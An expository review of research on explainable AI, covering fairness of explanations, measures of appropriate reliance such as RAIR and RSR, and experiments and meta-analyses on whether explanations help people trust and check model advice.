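An average can hide the fact that explanations are less accurate for some groups. Suppose a bank's explanations match its model in 90 percent of tests for the majority and 60 percent for a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants. The overall figure is 87 percent, but people in the minority are four times as likely as those in the majority to get a wrong explanation. They may spend months fixing something that had little to do with their refusal.

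Explanations can also be accurate for everyone but more useful to some people than to others. "Pay off 2,000 pounds of debt" is easier to follow for someone whose parents can lend them the money. Some researchers therefore compare how much effort people in different groups would need to turn a refusal into an approval. Deck and colleagues warn that developers can manipulate the counterfactual explanations used in these comparisons to hide a difference between groups.

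Popoola and Sheppard propose a general definition of fair explanations. Among people who are alike in every relevant input, explanations should follow the same distribution in each group:

P(explanation | relevant inputs, group A) = P(explanation | relevant inputs, group B).

The emergency-loan model meets this condition if the postcode counts as a relevant input, because people with the same three inputs then get the same explanation. Otherwise the model fails the condition, because 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B get an explanation that includes the postcode. Popoola and Sheppard exclude proxies from the relevant inputs, so reviewers have to decide what counts as a proxy before they can apply the definition.

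The definition could also encourage a bank to change the explanations instead of the model. If a model treats two groups differently, faithful explanations of its decisions should differ too. The bank could make the explanations match by leaving out the postcode, but this would only conceal the problem. It should change the model first and then check whether the explanations still differ.

Popoola and Sheppard also want people in every group to be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it, but know of no existing measure of this. The bank could begin to measure it by asking refused applicants in both groups what they think they would have to change to get a loan. It could then run the model with those changes and compare how often each group was right.

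## Do explanations make people's trust follow a model's reliability?

A loan officer benefits most from a model if he follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Many researchers have tested whether explanations help people do this, and their results depend a good deal on what they measured.

### Why questionnaires and agreement rates mislead

Asking people how much they trust a model is the easiest way to measure trust, but their answers are only a rough guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared). Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly wouldn't show whether the advice people followed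 was correct.

Researchers can instead count how often people agree with the model, but this doesn't show whether people agree with it when it is right. Suppose a model chooses between two answers in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. Two officers each agree with it 80 times. One agrees only when the model is right and gets all 100 cases right. The other agrees in all 20 cases where the model is wrong and in 60 where it is right, so he gets only 60 right.

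Agreement also includes cases where the advice made no difference. If the officer had already decided to refuse Clara and the model then recommended refusing her, nobody can tell from their agreement whether he relied on the model or on his own judgment.

### Counting changes of mind

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) measures how often people accept advice that would correct their mistake:

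RAIR = wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that meet right advice.

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) measures how often people resist advice that would lead them astray:

RSR = right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that meet wrong advice.

Both range from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to listen would score 1 on both.

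An invented example shows why it takes two numbers. A person judges 100 cases with two possible answers, and the advice is right in 80 of them. She does this once without explanations and once, on similar cases, with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Follows wrong advice | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
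| Gap between the two rates | 35 points | 20 points |
| Correct final answers | 60 + 12 = 72 | 72 + 6 = 78 |

Her accuracy rises by six points, yet she has become worse at telling right advice from wrong.

RAIR and RSR also depend on her first answers. Suppose her first answer is wrong in 30 of the 80 cases where the advice is right, and right in 15 of the 20 cases where the advice is wrong. Without explanations, she corrects 10 of the 30 mistakes and keeps 12 of the 15 right answers, so her RAIR is 33 percent and her RSR is 80 percent. With explanations, she corrects 22 and keeps only 6, so her RAIR rises to 73 percent and her RSR falls to 40 percent.

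Her accuracy improves because most of the advice is right, so following more of it pays even if she chooses badly which advice to follow. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give a formula for separating the two effects. If advice is right with probability *p* and someone follows a share *A* of it at random, their expected accuracy is

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

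Without explanations, she follows 68 pieces of advice. Following 68 at random would give 60.8 right answers on average, so her choice of which to follow adds 11.2. With explanations, she follows 86. Following 86 at random would give 71.6 right answers on average, so her choice adds only 6.4.

This matters when conditions change. If a recession cuts the model's accuracy to 60 percent and she keeps following right and wrong advice at the same rates, she will get 69 answers right without explanations and 66 with them. At these rates, explanations improve her accuracy only while the advice is right more than two thirds of the time. It also matters if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. At the model's original accuracy, she rejects right advice 8 times with explanations instead of 20, but accepts wrong advice 14 times instead of 8. If accepting wrong advice is more than twice as bad as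 rejecting right advice, she is better off without explanations.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who tried to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Everyone read 16 reviews, giving an answer for each, then seeing the AI's advice and answering again. Half of them also saw the words that had influenced the AI, highlighted by LIME. The AI normally classified 86 percent of reviews correctly, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This was a good choice because following more of the advice indiscriminately would not improve accuracy.

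| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust (seven-point scale) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

With explanations, people corrected more of their mistakes, and the difference was just about statistically significant. RSR did not change significantly, so Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people hadn't simply become more willing to follow the AI. A trust questionnaire alone would have shown no effect of the explanations.

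That conclusion is a little too confident. Each percentage for RAIR and RSR has a standard error of about 3 points, so the real change in RSR could plausibly range from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 6. The experiment can't rule out that people lost as much self-reliance as they gained in AI reliance. The comparison of accuracy before and after advice favours explanations, but the final accuracy of the two groups didn't differ significantly.

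Other explanations have produced a trade-off more like the one in the invented example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but their RSR was somewhere between 1 and 25 percent lower than that of people who saw no explanation.

### Competing measures

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found three approaches. Ten experiments took what the reviewers call the traditional view and measured only whether the final answer followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used the view behind RAIR and RSR. The other two took a "dominance" view and measured whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

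These approaches classify some cases differently. Suppose the officer wrongly decides to refuse an applicant, the model also wrongly recommends refusal, and he keeps his decision. On the traditional view, this is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave it out because the advice only confirmed what he already thought. On the dominance view, it is harmful reliance, but separate from cases where advice leads someone to abandon a right answer.

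The resulting rates can differ widely. In the invented example, the person without explanations follows 8 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 40 percent. If we count only the right answers she gave up, the rate is 3 of 15, or 20 percent. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those 3 by all 45 cases where she and the AI first disagreed, which gives 7 percent. All three figures describe the same behaviour, so comparing over-reliance rates between studies without checking the formula is unwise.

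Schoeffer and colleagues point out that asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice doesn't match many real decisions, where nobody makes an independent judgement first. People may also stick to a first answer because they have already committed to it. An officer who normally sees the model's estimate as soon as he opens the file might rely on it more than he would in such an experiment.

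RAIR and RSR also have no threshold for how much of each is enough. Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance is that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The person in the invented example gets 65 answers right alone and the AI gets 80, so she fails this standard with or without explanations. The hotel-review group that saw explanations also failed it, because its final accuracy was not significantly better than its accuracy before any advice.

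### Three experiments that shaped the question

Around 2020, researchers began to test whether explanations calibrate trust. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked 72 online workers to guess from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker judged 40 records, and some saw the model's confidence in each prediction. This helped to calibrate their trust, as they followed the model more when its confidence was higher, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need information the model lacks, because otherwise someone who correctly doubts a prediction has no better answer.

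A follow-up experiment replaced the confidence figures with a feature attribution for each prediction. The attributions did not calibrate trust as the confidence figures had. An attribution can look much the same whether the model's confidence is high or close to chance, so it is not an obvious guide to when to doubt the model.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues published a larger study in 2021. They noticed that explanations had improved decisions in earlier experiments only when the AI alone did better than both the people alone and the best human-AI team. In that situation, as in the invented example, anything that persuades people to follow the AI will raise their score. So they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. About 1,600 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.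 The AI judged 84 percent of the reviews correctly and answered 65 percent of the logic questions correctly.

People working with the AI could be more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. One design, which adapted the explanation to the AI's confidence, did somewhat better in Schemmer and colleagues' summary of earlier research. They list its effect on appropriate reliance as positive and that of ordinary feature attributions as negative.

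The comparison group in this study also saw the AI's confidence, which makes the test demanding. Explanations might look better when compared with predictions alone, but a bank that can show its officers a confidence figure needs to know what an explanation would add to it.

In the third experiment, the one on apartment prices, only some people could see the model's weights. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published it in 2021 as part of a series with 3,800 participants. They included both typical apartments and odd ones, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model gave bathrooms a large weight, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the weights had the information to work this out, but they were less likely to correct the mistake than people who saw only the model's prediction. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted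 people from the apartment itself.

This result is some evidence against the view that unfaithfulness is the main problem with explanations, because it shows that even a perfectly faithful explanation can make people worse at catching a mistake. The model was a weighted sum, and people saw its actual weights, so the display was accurate.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a different display. In the experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some people saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the system's result from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two sources agreed.

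People followed the advice more when they saw that the sources agreed, although agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right. Seeing that the sources disagreed didn't change their decisions. Written explanations made people more accurate, but Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people following the advice more overall. When advice is right three quarters of the time, following it more often is enough to raise the average score.

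The people in this experiment were reasonable to trust agreement between separate sources, since it usually is a sign that something is true, and the researchers had deliberately broken that link. The stronger evidence against the display is that people ignored disagreement, which they might have been expected to treat as a warning.

### What the pooled studies show

Single experiments differ in their tasks, models and participants, so researchers have also combined them in meta-analyses. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. They are fairly sure the average correlation is positive (95 percent interval 0.17 to 0.22), but it is weak. Explainability would account for only about 4 percent of the variation in trust. The studies' results also varied much more than chance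 would explain.

This finding doesn't show whether trust is calibrated to reliability. The correlation would be positive if explanations made people trust every model more, including the bad ones. If explanations worked perfectly, people would trust good models more and bad models less, which might leave no overall correlation. A study of only bad models should ideally find a negative one. To test calibration, researchers need to compare people's trust in models, or in predictions, that differ in reliability.

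Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. People's answers may reflect things unrelated to the system's quality. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed people their carbon footprints. The participants appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated their footprints, but it didn't much affect their trust. They trusted the tool mostly because researchers, rather than a company, had made it.

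Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments that measured how many decisions people got right. The meta-analysis covered 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which assigned people to separate groups. Since the tasks differed in difficulty, Haag converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

(average score in one group − average score in the other) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores.

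The standard deviation measures how much people within a group typically differ from one another. If it is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means that one group scored 5 points higher on average. (Haag used a version called Hedges' *g*, which includes a small correction for studies with few participants.)

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
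| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, advice and explanations together would add about 5 points to the score of someone working unaided, while adding explanations to the advice would add less than 1 point. A randomly chosen person with both would outscore a randomly chosen person with no help about 64 percent of the time, but would outscore someone with the advice alone only about 53 percent of the time.

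Even the small benefit of explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on problems such as unclear randomisation, participants dropped after the experiment had begun, and selective reporting. Studies with a lower risk of bias tended to show smaller effects, and across the 17 studies at low risk, the effect was not significantly different from zero. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of fewer studies, also found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions.

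The kind of explanation made little difference. Haag found effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. But a few results were far from the average, so some explanations may have helped or harmed people considerably on particular tasks.

Accuracy alone can't show whether people became better at judging advice, as Haag acknowledges. In the invented example, accuracy rose by six points while the person's judgement got worse. Judgement can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose explanations lead her to reject all 20 pieces of wrong advice but make her so cautious that she follows only 52 of the 80 right ones. She would get 72 answers right, as before. The gap between how often she follows right advice and how often she follows wrong advice would have grown from 35 to 65 percentage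 points, but an analysis of accuracy would show no effect.

An average effect near zero counts against the common claim that adding an explanation will reliably lead to better decisions, but it does not prove that explanations leave people's judgement unchanged. To measure calibration, a meta-analysis would need to pool separate rates for how often people followed right advice and wrong advice. Many experiments have the data to calculate these rates, but their papers often report only the accuracy of the final decisions.

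Raees and Papangelis's review comes closer to the question, though it counts results instead of pooling them. Of its 22 studies, seven found that a change to the system or task improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. The changes included explanations, second opinions, and steps that force people to think before they see the advice. The review lists ordinary feature-based and example-based explanations among the changes that had no effect.

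### Are explanations at fault, or the experiments?

Afroogh and colleagues argue that the field of explainable AI took user trust as its main goal, following a research programme that the American defence agency DARPA announced in 2016, and has not achieved it. They cite the psychologist Robert Hoffman and others, who analysed 34 explanation systems and found that most offered shallow explanations, such as the surface features of an input. The systems that best helped people make sense of an AI let them interact with it and see how it adapted, but few systems did this.

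Afroogh and colleagues would put the effort into verification instead. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and people would rely on the system because of its results. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools can be useful for other purposes, such as finding bugs, and their criticism does not extend to inherently interpretable models.

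The invented example gives them some support. Someone who knew from careful testing that the advice was right 80 percent of the time, and followed all of it, would get 80 answers right, compared with 72 without explanations and 78 with them. But this person would also accept all 20 wrong pieces of advice. Testing can show that a model is weak on a whole class of cases, such as the bank's self-employed applicants. But a bank keeps loan officers to catch mistakes in individual cases, such as a postcode penalty that is out of date for one applicant, and the officer can't find those from test results.

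Defenders of explanations can reply that the experiments have mostly tested the wrong people. In 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies, the participants were lay people or online workers, and nearly half of the studies used tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. In the hotel-review task, people were right only 54 or 55 percent of the time before they saw any advice, barely better than guessing. Someone who doesn't know what a fake review looks like can't use highlighted words to check the AI. But an experienced lender who sees "+3 for postcode" can object, because they know what usually matters in a loan.

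The stakes in these experiments are also low. An online worker who misjudges a hotel review loses a few cents, so it may be sensible to accept the AI's answer and move on. If trust requires some vulnerability, as Jacovi and colleagues argue, many of these experiments may hardly measure it.

This defence is a reasonable explanation of why the experiments might have missed a benefit, but it isn't evidence that experts do benefit. The data scientists who invented reasons for the strange jump at age 38 were experts in machine learning, and experts on a subject might be just as quick to explain away what they see. Some of the tasks were also familiar. Most adults can tell whether a beer review is favourable, yet in Bansal and colleagues' study explanations still made participants accept more wrong answers. The defence would be much stronger if experiments with loan officers or doctors, working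 on their usual cases, found that explanations widened the gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* that researchers should stop using trust to evaluate explanations. They trace the habit to the early 2000s, when developers of recommendation systems added explanations so that a sceptical public would accept the recommendations. Those developers usually understood their own systems and had good reason to want them accepted. But the developers of neural networks, like the public, often couldn't say why the networks worked.

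Davis and colleagues worry that designers who aim for trust will get it without earning it. They compare this to "metric hacking", in which people improve a measurement instead of the thing it is meant to measure. They would rather let trust grow as people use a system that proves reliable and helpful. On this view, researchers should measure trust only in long-term studies of real use, and otherwise test whether an explanation helps someone do a task.

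They list five kinds of task: checking and debugging a model, choosing between models, understanding how a model behaves, making decisions with a model, and challenging a model's decision. Each needs its own test. For debugging, researchers could collect a model's mistakes and agree on the cause of each one. They would then show the mistakes to two groups of developers, one with explanations and one without, and count how often each group identified the cause. For challenging a decision, the bank could ask refused applicants like Tom to find an error in their files, with and without an explanation.

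In each test, everyone does the same task, but the researchers decide at random who sees the explanation. If the two groups do equally well, the explanation has failed. Davis and colleagues also recommend measuring how well people and the model each do alone. They describe a study in which people used a model to identify trees from photographs of leaves. People who saw only the model's answers were about as accurate as the model alone, which suggests that they simply accepted its answers. People who also saw explanations did better than the model. Designers of explanations hope for this result, but it comes from only one study.

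The proposal has a clear advantage over trust questionnaires, because an explanation can't pass merely by making people feel better about a model. It also allows an explanation to be useful for one purpose and useless for another. The attributions that failed to help people judge census records might still help an engineer find a faulty input. A fair test of an explanation for Tom would be whether he can contest his refusal, regardless of how much he trusts the bank afterwards.

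When people make decisions with a model, though, usefulness needs a careful definition. If the bank tested explanations on the person in the invented example, it would find that her score rose from 72 to 78 and might conclude that they had helped. If it also measured the model separately, as Davis and colleagues advise, it would find that she still did worse than the model's 80, which they would take as a sign that the bank should perhaps automate the task. But the scores still wouldn't show that she now accepts 14 of the model's 20 wrong answers instead of 8. To find that out, the bank would have to count right and wrong advice separately, and it should do so before it relies on her to catch the model's mistakes.

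## When do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Explanations add little to people's accuracy on average, but in a few experiments they have helped a great deal. In most of these, the explanation made checking the model's answer much easier than working it out. For example, someone may need several minutes to find a way through a large maze, but only seconds to trace a highlighted route and see whether it crosses a wall. An attribution for Clara's refusal doesn't make the decision easy to check in this way, because reading "+7 for debt share" doesn't tell the loan officer whether Clara would repay.

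### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People who receive advice can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. Accepting it takes no effort, so they will check only if checking is cheap enough or a mistake would cost them enough. Put simply, checking is worthwhile if

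*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would find and fix the mistake, *L* is the loss from a mistake, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose the advice is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents. A check that always finds and fixes the mistake is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, the same check is worth up to a fifth of a cent. An explanation can encourage checking by making it easier (lowering *c*) or more likely to succeed (raising *d*).

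On this view, many explanations failed in earlier experiments because they saved people no effort. Reading a model's argument about a comprehension question takes about as much work as reading the passage. If a model estimates the calories in a photographed meal by listing the ingredients, checking each ingredient is about as hard as judging the whole meal.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes that had four exits, only one of which was the true way out. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80 percent of the time, about as often as people did by themselves. When it was wrong, the route it gave as an explanation went through a wall. The five experiments had 731 participants in all, and some of them reused data from earlier ones:

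| What the researchers varied | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted route | 340 | The route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes |
| Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right...") | 170 | People over-relied more with written directions |
| How obvious the explanation made a mistake | 31 | Over-reliance fell to zero with the most obvious version |
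| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per maze | 114 | The larger bonus reduced over-reliance |
| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | People gave up more in harder mazes and for highlighted routes |

The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people who saw them did no better than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. This is good evidence that the effort of using an explanation matters as well as its content.

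The result with zero over-reliance is less impressive. In that version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong exit. But a program that can colour the illegal part of a route can already detect that the answer is wrong, and could look for another one. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that people reject advice when they know it is wrong.

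Even the ordinary highlighted routes were unusually good explanations, because anyone who followed one would always find the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP and similar methods don't necessarily show whether a prediction is right. The maze experiments mostly varied *c* and *L* in the formula, while *d* stayed close to 1 for anyone who checked. With a feature attribution, *d* may be close to zero.

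### Which answers can people check?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) focuses on this second problem. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take a very long time to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring link by link.

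Fok and Weld classified explanations from earlier studies, covering 29 tasks. They judged that only five of the explanations let people verify the answer, and in all five cases people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 cases, but in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld already knew how the studies had turned out when they classified the explanations, which may have influenced their view of borderline cases.

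The same kind of explanation can let people verify a model's answer in one task but not in another. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. But if a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, which may end by calling the film terrible.

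An attribution sometimes reveals a serious fault, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely leads to better decisions. A model often makes a mistake for a plausible reason, so the explanation doesn't look wrong. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a doctor who notices the stray mark still has to read the scan from scratch to find out whether the patient has cancer.

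If people can check answers easily, even a poor model can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who can identify 80 percent of images alone and works with an AI that is right about only 10 percent. If she can always tell when it is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself, so her expected accuracy is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82.

They also argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. A mathematician may guess an answer and then construct a proof. The proof misrepresents how she found the answer, but it lets others check it. This is convincing for mazes and proofs, but less so for Tom, who wants to contest the bank's actual reasons and would gain nothing from a better argument for refusing him.

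Nobody can verify a prediction that Clara will default, because it concerns the future. Fok and Weld point out that two borrowers with identical applications may behave differently, so the same advice can be right for one and wrong for the other. No explanation based on the applications could show which borrower is which. But an explanation can make some of the facts behind a decision easy to check. If a loan officer learns that a missed payment counted against Tom, the officer can look for it in Tom's bank statements. So explanations should help loan officers catch errors in a file much more than errors of prediction.

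### Visual puzzles and logic questions

If explanations help by reducing the effort of checking a model's answer, the same kind of explanation may work well for one task and badly for another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports some support for this from three experiments with science and engineering students.

In the first two experiments, students saw a grid of shapes and chose the missing panel. The 27 students in the first experiment answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written rationale or a heat map of the parts of the picture that influenced the model. They could change their answer at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 percent to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation didn't raise it further (48.8 percent). Only the explanation made them more confident,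 raising their average confidence rating from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. When the AI was wrong, they were right about a third of the time both before and after the explanation.

In the second experiment, 100 students each saw one kind of help or none, and the AI was right about six puzzles out of ten. Students who saw its answer did much better than those who worked alone, but no kind of extra information clearly improved on the answer alone. Students who read rationales corrected 13 out of 80 AI mistakes (16.2 percent), while those who saw the probability the model gave to each option corrected 30 out of 80 (37.5 percent). Each group had only 20 students, and the differences in correction rates between the groups were not statistically significant.

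The third experiment used logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60 percent of the time, and 80 students saw one of four displays:

| What students saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
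| Answer and the model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This time the model's rationales helped students accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Students who read the rationales were the only group to do better than the AI, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. The advantage in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence on corrections is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which may be a copying error.

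Cohen and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is the form of the rationales. To check a written claim about a pattern of shapes, a reader has to translate the words back into the picture. A logic question and its rationale are both in words, so they are easier to compare.

But this can't fully explain the difference, because the experts' explanations were also in words and helped much less. Those explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study, where they covered questions from the same test and made people accept more wrong answers. The two tasks also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the rationales for the puzzles, and the researchers had to tell it how many shapes some of them contained because it had trouble counting. ChatGPT-5 wrote the rationales for the logic questions. Better reasoning may therefore account for much of the difference. Using the same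 model's rationales for both tasks would be a fairer test.

### What written rationales do to their readers

Other experiments from 2026 studied readers who can't easily work out the answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight difficult maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They judged whether an AI's answer to each question was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

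Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
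| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they told the two apart about as well as people who read two-sided arguments. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, was highest when people saw no explanation. The researchers conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a milder conclusion.

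Readers of the one-sided argument accepted wrong answers most often. They also liked it best, finding it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, compared with 56.5 percent for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, knowing only the question and the answer.

The two-sided arguments are promising because they produced the fewest wrong acceptances. But each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so a fall from 54 to 47 percent could easily be due to chance. Readers may also need more time, since they have two arguments to weigh. Fok and Weld discuss a related idea, in which an AI gives evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one.

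Rationales did less well when people had to predict facts about strangers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people read profiles of students or workers and predicted whether each student would pass a course or whether each worker earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Some also saw a rationale in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot.

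Accuracy hardly changed as the language became more persuasive, although the researchers had expected it to fall. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral rationale than when they saw only the prediction. Extremely persuasive rationales produced a smaller increase, perhaps because they seemed overdone. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People took longer to respond after extremely persuasive rationales, even though timing started only once the whole text had appeared.

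The account based on checking effort explains this fairly well. A rationale might mention that a student studies for eight hours a week and has never failed a class. The reader can easily confirm both facts in the profile and still not know whether the student passed, so checking them does little to reveal a wrong prediction.

Rationales are much easier to check when the mistake is in the text itself. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Each faulty solution contained one wrong calculation or one false premise. Fifty people looked for errors in solutions with six different formats, three of which show the main result:

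| Format | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Chose it as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then the steps | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

People found errors best in solutions written as plain steps, though slightly more of them preferred solutions that began with a plan. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, they most often chose solutions split into a series of smaller problems, but they raised the most false alarms in that format. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which format helps them check a solution.

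The exact ranking is uncertain because each person searched for errors in only one problem, which left at most 50 judgements per format, divided between faulty and correct solutions. The difference between 7.7 and 20.8 percent may come from about three extra false alarms. The low score for solutions with a plan is harder to dismiss, because people missed or mislocated more than 40 percent of the errors in them.

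### Does expertise protect people?

Evidence from doctors offers little support for the idea that explanations help experts more than they help the students and online workers studied in most experiments. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models that the clinicians consulted.

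| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models marked parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. A clinician who noticed this could have ignored the model and relied on their own judgement, which was right 73 percent of the time. But the heat maps only slightly reduced the biased models' harm to clinicians' accuracy, and that improvement could easily have been due to chance. Fok and Weld also list an experiment on treating sepsis among those where attributions did not help.

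These explanations were attributions and heat maps, which rarely let anyone verify a diagnosis. The experiment therefore shows that medical training didn't make up for a poor explanation. Doctors might do better with a rationale that cites a laboratory result or a passage in the patient's record, because they could look up the evidence and would understand it.

Trivia experts did better in a setting that gave them more to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players in nine teams. For some questions, each team gave its own answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems before making a final choice. Teams working with the systems did better than either people or AI alone. They abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7 percent of opportunities and failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9 percent.

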